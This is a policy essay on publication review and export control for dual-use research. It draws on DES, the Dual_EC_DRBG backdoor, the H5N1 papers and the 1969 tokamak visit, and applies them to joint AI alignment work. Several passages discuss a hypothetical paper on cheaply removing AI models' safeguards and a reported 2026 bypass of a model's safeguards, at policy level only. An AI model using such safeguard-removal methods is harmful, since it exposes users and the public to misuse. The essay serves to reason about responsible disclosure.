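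The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. IBM had designed it with advice from the NSA. The algorithm was public, but at the agency's request IBM would not discuss some of the reasoning behind it. This secrecy led academic cryptographers to suspect a hidden weakness, or "trapdoor", that only the NSA could use. They also complained that the 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys, was too short.

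The critics were wrong about the trapdoor. Some of the NSA's suggested changes had made DES stronger against a technique called differential cryptanalysis, but researchers outside government had no way to tell until they published the technique themselves more than a decade later. The critics were right about the key length. The NSA had pressed IBM for 48 bits and the two had compromised on 56, although Inman publicly denied in 1979 that his agency had weakened the standard. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

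The government chose the replacement through an open competition instead. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit designs for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). They had to publish each design in full and explain their choices. Fifteen designs qualified, and the competitors tried to break one another's to improve their own chances. Cryptographers found a serious flaw in one, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five, took comments for another year, and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

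In 2003 the NSA, which had once tried to keep cryptography out of foreign hands, approved AES, a foreign design, for top-secret American documents. It trusted the cipher because so many people had tried to break it in public. By 2011 the best known attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key was only about four times faster than trying every key.

Publishing a design isn't always enough, though. In 2006 NIST issued a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had written. Computers use such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys. The standard contained two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and did not explain where they came from. At each step the generator used its secret internal number s to compute two things:

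- from sQ, the random number it released
- from sP, its next internal number

Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is extremely hard. Suppose that whoever chose the points had picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. That person could take a released number, recover sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the part the generator left out, and multiply by d. The result is d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which gives the next internal number and therefore all the generator's later output.

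Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in August 2007. They did not claim that anyone had d, and nobody outside could check. NIST left the generator in the standard, and some companies kept using it. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness into an encryption standard, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and later removed it. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper Networks discovered that an intruder had altered its software. Outside researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q, presumably so that someone else would have the same power.

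Public review found the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year, but NIST took six more years to act on it. Alignment researchers could repeat this mistake with a shared test of whether models are honest. If one partner chose the pass mark or the test cases and would not explain the choice, outsiders might notice the problem but be unable to fix it. The partners would need to agree in advance that an unexplained choice is grounds for rejecting the test.

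The AES competition is a less certain guide for publishing attacks on AI models. Cryptographers could break the candidate ciphers freely because nobody depended on them yet, and a broken cipher dropped out of the competition. People already use the models that alignment researchers attack, so a published attack may work the same day. Biologists face a harder problem because they cannot withdraw a virus from use.

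### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each group produced an altered virus that spread between ferrets through the air. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

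The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce this recommendation, and it reviewed the manuscripts only after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September.

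The journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses. No system for doing this existed. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, how to stop recipients from passing the papers on, and what to do about American freedom-of-information and export law. The countries where the virus was circulating had a strong claim to the details. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia had earlier stopped sharing flu samples because it thought it got too little in return.

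In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, approving Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board had heard more about the benefits for surveillance. It also mattered that there was no workable way to share the details privately, so the practical alternative to full publication was to keep them from nearly everyone.

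Kawaoka's paper came out in May. The Dutch government said Fouchier first needed a licence, because it considered sending his manuscript to an American journal an export of dual-use technology. He applied under protest and received the licence in April, and *Science* published the paper in June. His employer still challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been entitled to demand a licence, but an appeal court annulled that judgment on procedural grounds in 2015, which left the question open.

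The board's critics could say that it delayed useful science by months and protected nothing. Its defenders could answer that the delay gave governments time to write rules for such experiments and to think about laboratory safety. Both are right, but the rules would have been more useful if governments had written them before the experiments.

### When review works

| | Secrecy orders, 1978 | Study Group scheme, 1981 | H5N1 review, 2011–12 |
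| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Any patent application an agency head thought harmful | Areas of cryptography announced by the NSA | Two finished papers |
| Reasons given to the author | None | As far as the NSA could | General ones |
| Time limit | None | "Promptly" | None |
| Appeal | None mentioned | Committee of five | None, but the board reconsidered |
| Way to share details privately | None | None | Proposed, never built |
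| Result | Both lifted after protests | 2 of about 46 papers raised concerns by 1982 | Both papers published in full |

The Study Group's scheme worked best, and its narrow scope was probably the main reason. Wallerstein thought it would not transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had few researchers and few troublesome papers, and the NSA, itself an expert user of cryptography, could judge a manuscript quickly. AI has many thousands of researchers, who often post their papers online without waiting for a journal. An office that tried to read every alignment paper would fall behind at once, so it would have to limit its review to a few specified kinds of result.

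When reviewers explain their objections, an author can argue back and other authors can learn what to avoid. Hellman had asked for an explanation and been refused. A reviewer can't always give the full reason without revealing the secret, but can at least say which passage is the problem and what kind of harm it could do.

A time limit determines what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond. When the NSF gave Adleman a grant in 1980, it required him to withhold any result that might need classifying, but for no more than 60 days while the government decided. The word "promptly" is a weaker safeguard than a fixed deadline, and it would be weaker still if the reviewer were less efficient than the NSA.

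A right of appeal is useful only if the people who decide the appeal have some independence from whoever wants the secrecy. Government officials chose all five members of the Study Group's appeal committee, but the agency that wanted the secrecy chose only two. Companies that let outsiders test their models often reserve a right to redact the findings, so authors need someone outside the company to appeal to.

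Cryptographers could manage without a private channel for sharing details cut from papers because the NSA rarely asked for cuts and was the party that most needed the details. The people who needed the details of the H5N1 research were scattered around the world, and nobody could organise access for them in the few months available. A joint alignment programme would be in a similar position to the H5N1 researchers, so it should set up a private channel before it has details to share.

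The rules the NSA is reportedly considering for AI in cryptography look more like the compulsory system the Study Group rejected. A right to see findings first, combined with security clearances, would help the agency catch a major paper, but would also exclude most of the people who could say whether the agency was being reasonable.

### A paper on removing a model's safeguards

Suppose a university team in a joint programme finds a cheap and reliable way to remove the safeguards from many AI models, including some that companies run on their own computers. The team wants to publish because the finding disproves developers' claims that their safeguards hold.

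The reviewers should start by asking what the paper adds. People with a model's weights can often undo its refusal training, so another way of doing this to an open-weight model gives an attacker little. The team should publish such a paper without review. A method needs review only if it is much easier than known ones or works on models that were previously hard to attack. Even then, most of the paper is harmless, including which types of safeguard failed, how often, and how the team measured this. The reviewers would ask the team to hold back only the working procedure, the code and any dangerous answers the models gave, and would explain why.

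How long to hold back a paper depends on whether anyone can use the time. A company that runs its own model can repair it, and security researchers commonly give software makers about 90 days before they publish a flaw. The programme could use a similar limit. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a delay helps only if the developers can use it to protect their next model or if others can prepare for the misuse. The reviewers should have to name who is preparing and for what.

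During the delay, the full paper would go to the developers of the affected models, to AI safety institutes in the partner countries, and to at least one independent team that tries to reproduce the result. Independent reproduction matters because a developer may say that the attack does not work or that it has fixed the problem, and readers of the shortened paper could not check. The independent team could publish its conclusion without describing the method. Someone other than the developer or the authors should choose that team.

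If the authors think the cuts go too far, they could appeal to a panel on which no single government or company appoints the majority. The panel should decide before the original deadline, so that an appeal can't be used to delay the paper. After the deadline, the authors could publish the full paper unless the panel had agreed to a further delay and given a new end date and a written reason.

Because the scheme is voluntary, it would not stop a researcher outside the programme from posting the same method. Its reviewers might also fail to recognise a paper's danger, as the NSA did when it read Rivest's proposal. A compulsory scheme would still face this second risk.

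## Working under export controls, and what restrictions cost science

Researchers can ignore a voluntary review committee's advice, but export control is law, and an American who deliberately breaks it can go to prison for up to 20 years. It also applies much earlier in a project. Two collaborators can commit an illegal export in their first conversation, long before they have a finished paper for a committee to review.

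### How a conversation becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing a controlled design to a colleague abroad is an export, and so is explaining it over the phone.

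An export can take place inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule on deemed exports, under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, a professor in California who shows a doctoral student from Shanghai how to make a controlled chip has exported the technique to China. The professor could explain it freely if the student were a permanent resident of the United States.

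Most exports do not need a licence. Whether one does depends on the technology, the country it is going to, who will use it and for what. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, which Bucknall and colleagues note that academics may have to consult before working with someone in a rival country. BIS can also write to a single company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular item. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation.

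American laboratories have many foreign students, and few laboratories could work normally if they had to check every explanation against the export control list. They rarely have to, because the government largely exempts research meant for publication. The exemption came out of an argument about the Soviet Union in the early 1980s.

### The Corson report

American officials feared at the time that the Soviet Union was using American science to improve its weapons. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel heard from both sides of the cryptography dispute, including Hellman, Rivest and Admiral Inman, who had since moved to the CIA.

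The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), recommended leaving all university research unrestricted, whether basic or applied, unless the technology met every one of four criteria:

- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of production.
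- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel thought the government should consider classifying government-funded research that would demonstrably lead to military products within a short time. Some research would meet all four criteria without justifying classification. The panel accepted written agreements between the government and the university for these "gray areas," but limited what they could contain. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from taking part in a project, but not from entering the building or attending courses. It could also ask for certain manuscripts when the author submitted them to a publisher. The funding agency would then have 60 days to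 request changes, but could not require them.

The panel advised the government not to use export rules in the gray areas. It also wanted officials to record and count every restriction they placed on scientific communication through such agreements.

One member, Harold Shapiro, endorsed the recommendations but pointed out that the report took American defence policy as given, including its general approach to secrecy. The criteria can help an official decide whether research would strengthen an adversary, but not whether a country should be treated as an adversary in that field, which is often the harder question in AI safety.

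### The 1985 directive and the exemption

In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive repeats the Corson panel's finding that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the transfer of technology to the Soviet Union. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", and distinguishes it from proprietary research and industrial development.

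Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency must classify the research, and it should consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. The directive is simpler than the Corson scheme because it has no gray area. Researchers know from the start whether their work is secret.

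The directive makes one exception, for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control rests on a statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that this was a loophole. In 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, noted that Congress had since used a statute to move all satellites out of the Commerce Department's jurisdiction and under the stricter rules for arms. The change covered research satellites, their scientific instruments and related data.

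The export regulations have their own version of the policy, the fundamental research exemption, which exempts technology or software that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Company scientists can qualify too, if their employer leaves them free to publish. The regulations also do not cover information that is already public, whoever produced it.

The exemption covers a project's results, but not everything used to produce them. If a chip company lends a university a controlled design or piece of equipment, that item remains controlled even though the university's paper is exempt.

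Researchers lose the exemption if they accept restrictions on their results for commercial or national security reasons. The clearest case is giving a sponsor the right to veto publication. A sponsor may still read the draft to protect a patent or remove confidential information it supplied, as long as this delays publication only briefly. Universities are also wary of contracts that exclude foreigners from a project, because the exemption is based on open participation. The Corson panel would have allowed such contracts for research in a gray area.

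Universities defended this freedom before the directive existed. MIT objected to the 60-day review condition in Adleman's grant. According to Wallerstein, MIT considered the condition contrary to its policy and unnecessary, since it already sent such papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. The two sides agreed on different wording before Rivest received his grant in 1981.

The same distinction applies when an AI company lets outsiders study its model. The researchers probably keep the exemption if the company can only remove its own trade secrets from the paper, but probably lose it if the company can block an embarrassing result. Losing the exemption brings their foreign colleagues under export law, and the veto also makes the findings less credible.

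Export controls also complicate prepublication review in a joint programme. Suppose researchers write a paper on removing AI safeguards and agree to withhold the working procedure but share it privately with safety institutes in the partner countries. Once they decide not to publish the procedure, they can no longer rely on an exemption for work intended for publication, so they would need approval from the governments involved to share it.

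### An alignment result under the Corson criteria

A university team working with an American AI company might discover a training method that makes the company's best model much less likely to deceive its operators. The Corson criteria no longer have any official role, but they are still a reasonable test of whether to restrict such a method.

The method clearly meets the first criterion, because AI is developing rapidly and another developer could start trying the method within days of reading about it. It probably meets the second too, because AI is dual-use and a training method is a production technique. An interpretability finding about a finished model would be a more doubtful case.

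The third criterion is much harder to meet, because the government would have to show that the method would soon give a rival a significant military advantage. An army might trust a more honest model with more important work, as RAND's comparison with seatbelts suggests, but it would still have to build, test and adopt the system. The government's case would be stronger if the training also greatly improved the model's general ability, which the team can measure.

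The United States is also unlikely to be the only source. Chinese laboratories train very capable models and publish many of their methods. But if the method depends on something peculiar to the closed model, the United States could be the only source for a while. The panel did not say how long a monopoly must last to count. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a 60-day review could use up most of the period in which the restriction would be useful.

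The panel required research to meet all four criteria before it could be restricted. The honesty method meets only two, so the team should be free to publish. A cheap way to remove the safeguards from a closed model that is exceptionally good at hacking would be a stronger candidate for restriction, because it has a direct military use and could give an immediate advantage. The decision would depend on whether other people could do the same thing with models they already had.

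That question came up in June 2026, when the US government restricted two Anthropic models after learning of a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without bypassing safeguards. If that was right, the restriction failed the fourth criterion. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts.

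The criteria also concern only one hostile state. They omit criminals and terrorists, who could use a method for removing safeguards without giving any country a military advantage. A joint programme would have to add a separate test for such misuse.

### American rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It has also tried to stop Chinese companies from obtaining the chips through foreign subsidiaries. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* reports that new guidance covers future purchases by such subsidiaries but lets existing data centres keep operating.

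The rules on model weights are less clear. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have put the weights of the most capable closed models on the control list and limited how many chips many countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the administration has a policy of not enforcing it. On either account, the government is not applying a general licence requirement to model weights.

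The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the department sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

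The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. HSF Kramer adds that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in the meantime so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department also treated using a model over the internet as exporting it, which was new and more important for researchers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be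 largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Harvard Law Review also doubts that the letter was lawful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a model's answers a release.

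The reviewers think that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. As a rough guide, a foreign alignment researcher faces fairly little legal risk when sending prompts to a closed model, but should expect to involve a lawyer if the work requires its weights. The June letter changed this in one afternoon, however, and would have stopped a foreign safety researcher from running even a simple test.

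The government also has a milder tool. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily let officials examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary this review is, because Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model and received the letter anyway.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as part of a revised catalogue that also covers solar power and biotechnology. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Exporters could apply for permission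 to export other items, including some designs for AI chips.

The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. It also does not cover the use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Chinese draft is therefore more permissive on remote access than the American letter of June, although AsiaOne cites an earlier Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

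China's draft exemption for published work is narrower than the American one. The American exemption covers research in progress if the researchers intend to publish it, while the Chinese draft exempts only technology that is already public, so the first release could still be controlled. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day it published the draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration for releasing models openly within a week of that date.

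Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November, and the final rules may differ. Their effect will depend largely on how officials interpret broad entries such as "AI information processing technologies", which could cover much ordinary research or very little.

### A joint paper, step by step

In a hypothetical collaboration, a professor in California and a professor in Beijing want to test whether honesty training lasts when someone retrains a model for another purpose. They plan to run most experiments on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public, and then repeat one on a closed American model. The Californian group includes a doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. Neither university is on a sanctions list, and no sponsor can veto the paper.

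| Step | Licence under American rules? | Licence or registration under China's draft? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussing the question and the method | No, if they intend to publish | Only if the Beijing group explains an unpublished technique on the list |
| Experimenting on Kimi K3.1 Pro | No, the weights are public | No, for the same reason |
| Shipping advanced AI chips to Beijing | Yes | No |
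| Letting the Beijing group use computers in California remotely | Not on BIS's past advice, but less certain since June 2026 | No, unless the group uploads listed technology |
| Sending prompts to the closed American model | Not on BIS's past advice, but a letter could change this overnight | No |
| Giving the student the closed model's weights | Possibly, since this is probably a deemed export | No |
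| Exchanging drafts and code before publication | No, if they intend to publish both | Possibly, for listed technology leaving China |
| Sharing code that they have decided to withhold | Possibly | Possibly |
| Publishing the paper and code | No | Possibly, if this is the first release of listed technology |

"Possibly" in the American column means the exemption does not apply, but the researchers would still need to find out whether the item is on the control list or whether BIS has written to the company that owns it. In the Chinese column, "possibly" mostly reflects how broad the draft is.

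American export regulations specifically allow authors to send unpublished manuscripts, data and algorithms to foreign co-authors without a licence if they intend to make the material public. Other countries can be stricter, and the Netherlands required an export licence for Fouchier's influenza paper.

The professors can avoid most of the remaining trouble by how they divide the work. If the Californian group writes the code and posts it publicly as it goes, the Beijing group can download it like anyone else, and no unpublished technology has to leave China. The Californian group can also run the experiment on the closed model and send back the results. This is legally simple but weakens the paper, because the Chinese authors would be putting their names to an experiment they could not repeat. The leading American companies do not offer their models in China, so the Beijing group could not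 easily check even the prompts and answers.

Lawful collaboration can still attract suspicion. In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 American universities to audit their work with the foreign institutions on its "1286 list", according to the weekly trade bulletin of Shenzhen's Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2026). The list names institutions that the Pentagon links to improper technology transfer. After such an audit, a university may refuse a harmless project to avoid having to explain it later.

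### What restrictions have cost

Economists have measured some of the damage that restrictions do to research by studying cases in which a government or a scientific community suddenly cut off contact.

The broadest of these was the First World War, which interrupted the exchange of journals between enemy countries. Afterwards, scientific organisations in the Allied countries excluded German and Austrian scientists from international conferences and associations. The boycott formally ended in 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. The war disrupted both groups, but only the first lost access to the work it depended on most.

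After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents, which suggests that technology suffered too. Productivity fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Much of the decline came from losing a few excellent sources. In alignment research, a handful of companies have the most capable models, so a restriction that affected only those companies could be very damaging.

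Daniel Gross studied a more targeted policy in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 patent applications secret, many in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders together when the war ended, so Gross could compare what happened to these inventions afterwards with what happened to inventions that had never been secret.

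Fewer later inventions built on the secret ones, which were also harder for their owners to bring to market. Companies that had received secrecy orders moved their patenting into other areas, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after the orders had ended. Gross also found that the orders kept the inventions out of public view, which is useful evidence because governments often assume that secrecy works and don't check.

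The most recent episode, which involves no formal ban on publishing, began in 2018, when the US National Institutes of Health started investigating whether scientists it funded had failed to disclose foreign ties, chiefly with China. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia and co-authors, tracks the publications of more than 113,000 scientists in the United States from 2010 to 2021. It compares scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries.

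After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than the comparison group, and the gap was larger when the researchers took the publications' impact into account. The decline was steepest in fields that had received more money from the institutes and worked more with China. The institutes investigated only a small fraction of these scientists, so much of the effect probably came from people who became cautious without receiving a letter. An export rule that alignment researchers found hard to interpret could have the same effect.

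All three studies have the usual problems of natural experiments. Iaria and his co-authors cannot fully separate the effects of the boycott from those of the war that preceded it. Officials chose which inventions to make secret, and sensitive inventions may have differed from others in ways that mattered after the war. The last two years of Jia's data include the pandemic, which may have disrupted work in China more than work elsewhere. None of the studies concerns AI, where researchers can often download what they need. The boycott and the investigations were also much broader than anything the Corson panel would have allowed. The results suggest that restrictions harm science, and that the harm tends to be largest for the best research and can outlast the restrictions, but they do not provide an estimate of the harm from withholding one dangerous method.

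A more serious limitation is that none of the studies measures the harm that restriction may have prevented. Economists can find missing papers by comparing one group with another, but they have no similar way to count attacks that did not take place. Gross could show that secret inventions stayed hidden, but not what Germany or Japan would have done with them. The secrecy orders could have been worth far more than the lost patents if they delayed an enemy radar by six months, or nothing if the enemy already had something similar.

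Supporters and opponents of a restriction can therefore both cite history without settling much. The Corson panel's advice to record every restriction would help a little. A joint alignment programme could list each result it withheld and each licence a government refused, with the date and the harm officials expected. A year or two later, someone could check whether researchers elsewhere had published the same work and, if so, whether the harm had followed.

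## Letting a rival check a result: the 1969 tokamak visit and nuclear test measurements

Researchers who can lawfully work together still have to decide whether to believe one another. A rival's claims are especially hard to judge because the rival has reasons to exaggerate and may not let anyone look closely. Physicists and arms inspectors have found ways to check such claims, first in fusion research and later for nuclear weapons.

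### ZETA's neutrons

ZETA, a ring-shaped pinch machine at Harwell, was by far the largest fusion device in the world when it started up in 1957. On 30 August, its operators began to detect large numbers of neutrons, which deuterium can give off when it fuses. *Sixty years ago* (2018), published by ITER, the international fusion project in France, describes what followed. On 24 January 1958, Sir John Cockcroft told 400 reporters that the number of neutrons was about right for fusion, but that nobody had definitely proved where they came from. When they pressed him, he said he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion, and the next morning the Daily Sketch announced "A Sun of our own!"

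The doubt was about what had caused the neutrons. In a thermonuclear reaction the whole plasma is hot, and nuclei fuse because they collide at random at high speed. But nuclei can also fuse in a fairly cool plasma if an electric field accelerates a few of them into slower ones. These reactions also produce neutrons but are useless for a power station, because the fast nuclei lose most of their energy in collisions that don't cause fusion. In May 1958 Harwell's director announced that ZETA's neutrons had not come from a uniformly hot plasma. Time reported that fast atoms had apparently hit slow ones. Instabilities in the plasma were responsible, and at least 95% of the neutrons were not thermonuclear. Soviet experimenters working in secret had met the same false signal in 1952.

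Lyman Spitzer, who founded the American stellarator programme at Princeton, doubted the claim from the start. In a note published alongside Harwell's results in *Nature*, he pointed out that the figures did not fit the theory and that "some unknown mechanism" seemed to be at work. He could see the mismatch in the published numbers, but he could not identify the mechanism from Princeton. Harwell's own physicists settled the matter with further experiments on the machine and withdrew their claim within four months. A less honest laboratory could have kept the argument going much longer.

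### The claim from Novosibirsk

In August 1968 Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, announced at a conference in Novosibirsk that electrons in the T-3 tokamak had reached more than 10 million degrees and that the plasma had held its heat for 10 to 20 milliseconds. According to ITER's *August 1968*, Princeton's stellarator had never got above one million degrees or held its plasma for more than one millisecond.

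Western physicists doubted the result partly because, in their experience, other ring-shaped machines seemed to lose heat faster as the plasma got hotter, roughly in line with an empirical rule called Bohm's formula. Tokamaks appeared to hold their energy about ten times longer than the formula predicted.

The Soviet physicists had also measured the temperature indirectly. One method inferred the plasma's energy from its effect on the magnetic field. Smirnov (2009) reports in *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990* that Spitzer had dismissed their techniques as unreliable even before the conference. Mel Gottlieb, the director of Princeton's fusion laboratory, told Artsimovich at Novosibirsk that he must have measured "runaway electrons". The electric field that drives the current through a tokamak can accelerate a few electrons to much higher speeds than the rest, and these can make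 a cool plasma look hot. Gottlieb was accusing the Soviet team of much the same mistake Harwell had made, taking a few fast particles for general heat.

T-3 stood at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. Valery Chuyanov, who worked there, later recalled that the team had cautiously announced lower figures than its instruments showed. Nobody in the audience could have known that, so Artsimovich invited Sebastian Pease, the director of Britain's Culham laboratory, to have the temperature measured with British equipment.

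### How the Culham team measured the temperature

Culham had been developing a method called Thomson scattering for about five years. A laser sends a short pulse of single-wavelength light through the plasma, and free electrons scatter a tiny part of it to the side. Electrons moving towards the detector shorten the wavelength of the light they scatter, and those moving away lengthen it, much as a siren's pitch changes when an ambulance passes. The scattered light therefore covers a band of wavelengths.

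At 10 million degrees a typical electron moves at about 20,000 kilometres a second, so the band is wide. Its width is proportional to the square root of the temperature, so a tenfold rise in temperature makes it about three times as wide. The total scattered light also shows how many electrons there are. A few runaway electrons cannot make a cool plasma look hot in this measurement, because the ordinary electrons far outnumber them and scatter nearly all the light.

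The team was four scientists, Nicol Peacock, Peter Wilcock, Mike Forrest and Derek Robinson, and a technician, Harry Jones. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* says they took five tonnes of equipment to Moscow in the spring of 1969. They had to open the machine to fit windows, then align the laser beam through a complicated optical system. In the basement they felt severe vibrations from the flywheel generators that powered T-3. According to ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*, sand under the concrete had sunk, so the floor behaved like a drum skin. The team set up vibration-proof benches, but technical problems continued and the hosts grew impatient.

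The hosts were also listening in. One morning Robinson and his wife Marion said that a bulb in their kitchen had burnt out, and by the time she came back from shopping somebody had replaced it.

On 22 July the team finally got a clear signal. Robinson wrote in his notebook that it "Indicates Te=1 K eV", an electron temperature of one kiloelectronvolt, or nearly 12 million degrees. By early August the team had fired the laser into 88 bursts of plasma. *Nature* held its centenary edition for the results. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published in November, reports temperatures from 100 electronvolts to 1 kiloelectronvolt and agreement with other techniques wherever they could be compared directly.

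Princeton decided at once to convert its stellarator into a tokamak, and six months later the new machine matched T-3's results. This was a stronger check than the visit, because a different team had produced the same result on a different machine. But without the visit, Princeton would probably not have converted its stellarator, since its own director had thought the Soviet claim impossible. Laboratories in France, Japan and Germany also turned to tokamaks. According to UKAEA, the British atomic energy authority, most of the research at Culham did too from the early 1970s.

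### Why the visit worked

Magnetic fusion had been an open subject since 1958, so the Soviet hosts gave away no secrets by letting foreigners cut windows in the machine. The site was more sensitive because the Soviet nuclear weapons programme had begun there. UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow* (2019) notes that the trip required top-level clearance.

The visitors also used their own instrument, a laser from Culham. If they had relied on Soviet instruments, a sceptic could still have doubted the equipment. To reject the result after the laser measurements, a sceptic had to believe that the British physicists had also made a mistake, and that it had led them to the same answer as the Soviet team.

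Finally, both sides stood to gain from the check. Artsimovich had a true result that few people accepted, and confirming it would make his design the leading one in the world. The British would get a high-profile demonstration of their laser method. The invitation was also some evidence for the claim, because a laboratory that had invented its figures would have been foolish to issue it.

The most vocal doubters worked at Princeton, but Artsimovich only needed to invite a team that Princeton trusted. If a company refused to admit its most hostile critics, a joint alignment programme could likewise use a team those critics trusted. But the critics would need some say in choosing the team, or they would have little reason to accept its findings.

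### Measuring the other side's bomb

Nuclear weapons are secret, and a government accused of cheating on a treaty may not want inspectors to learn the truth. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for many years, though both said they were complying. Each monitored the other from abroad with seismometers, which record waves travelling through the earth.

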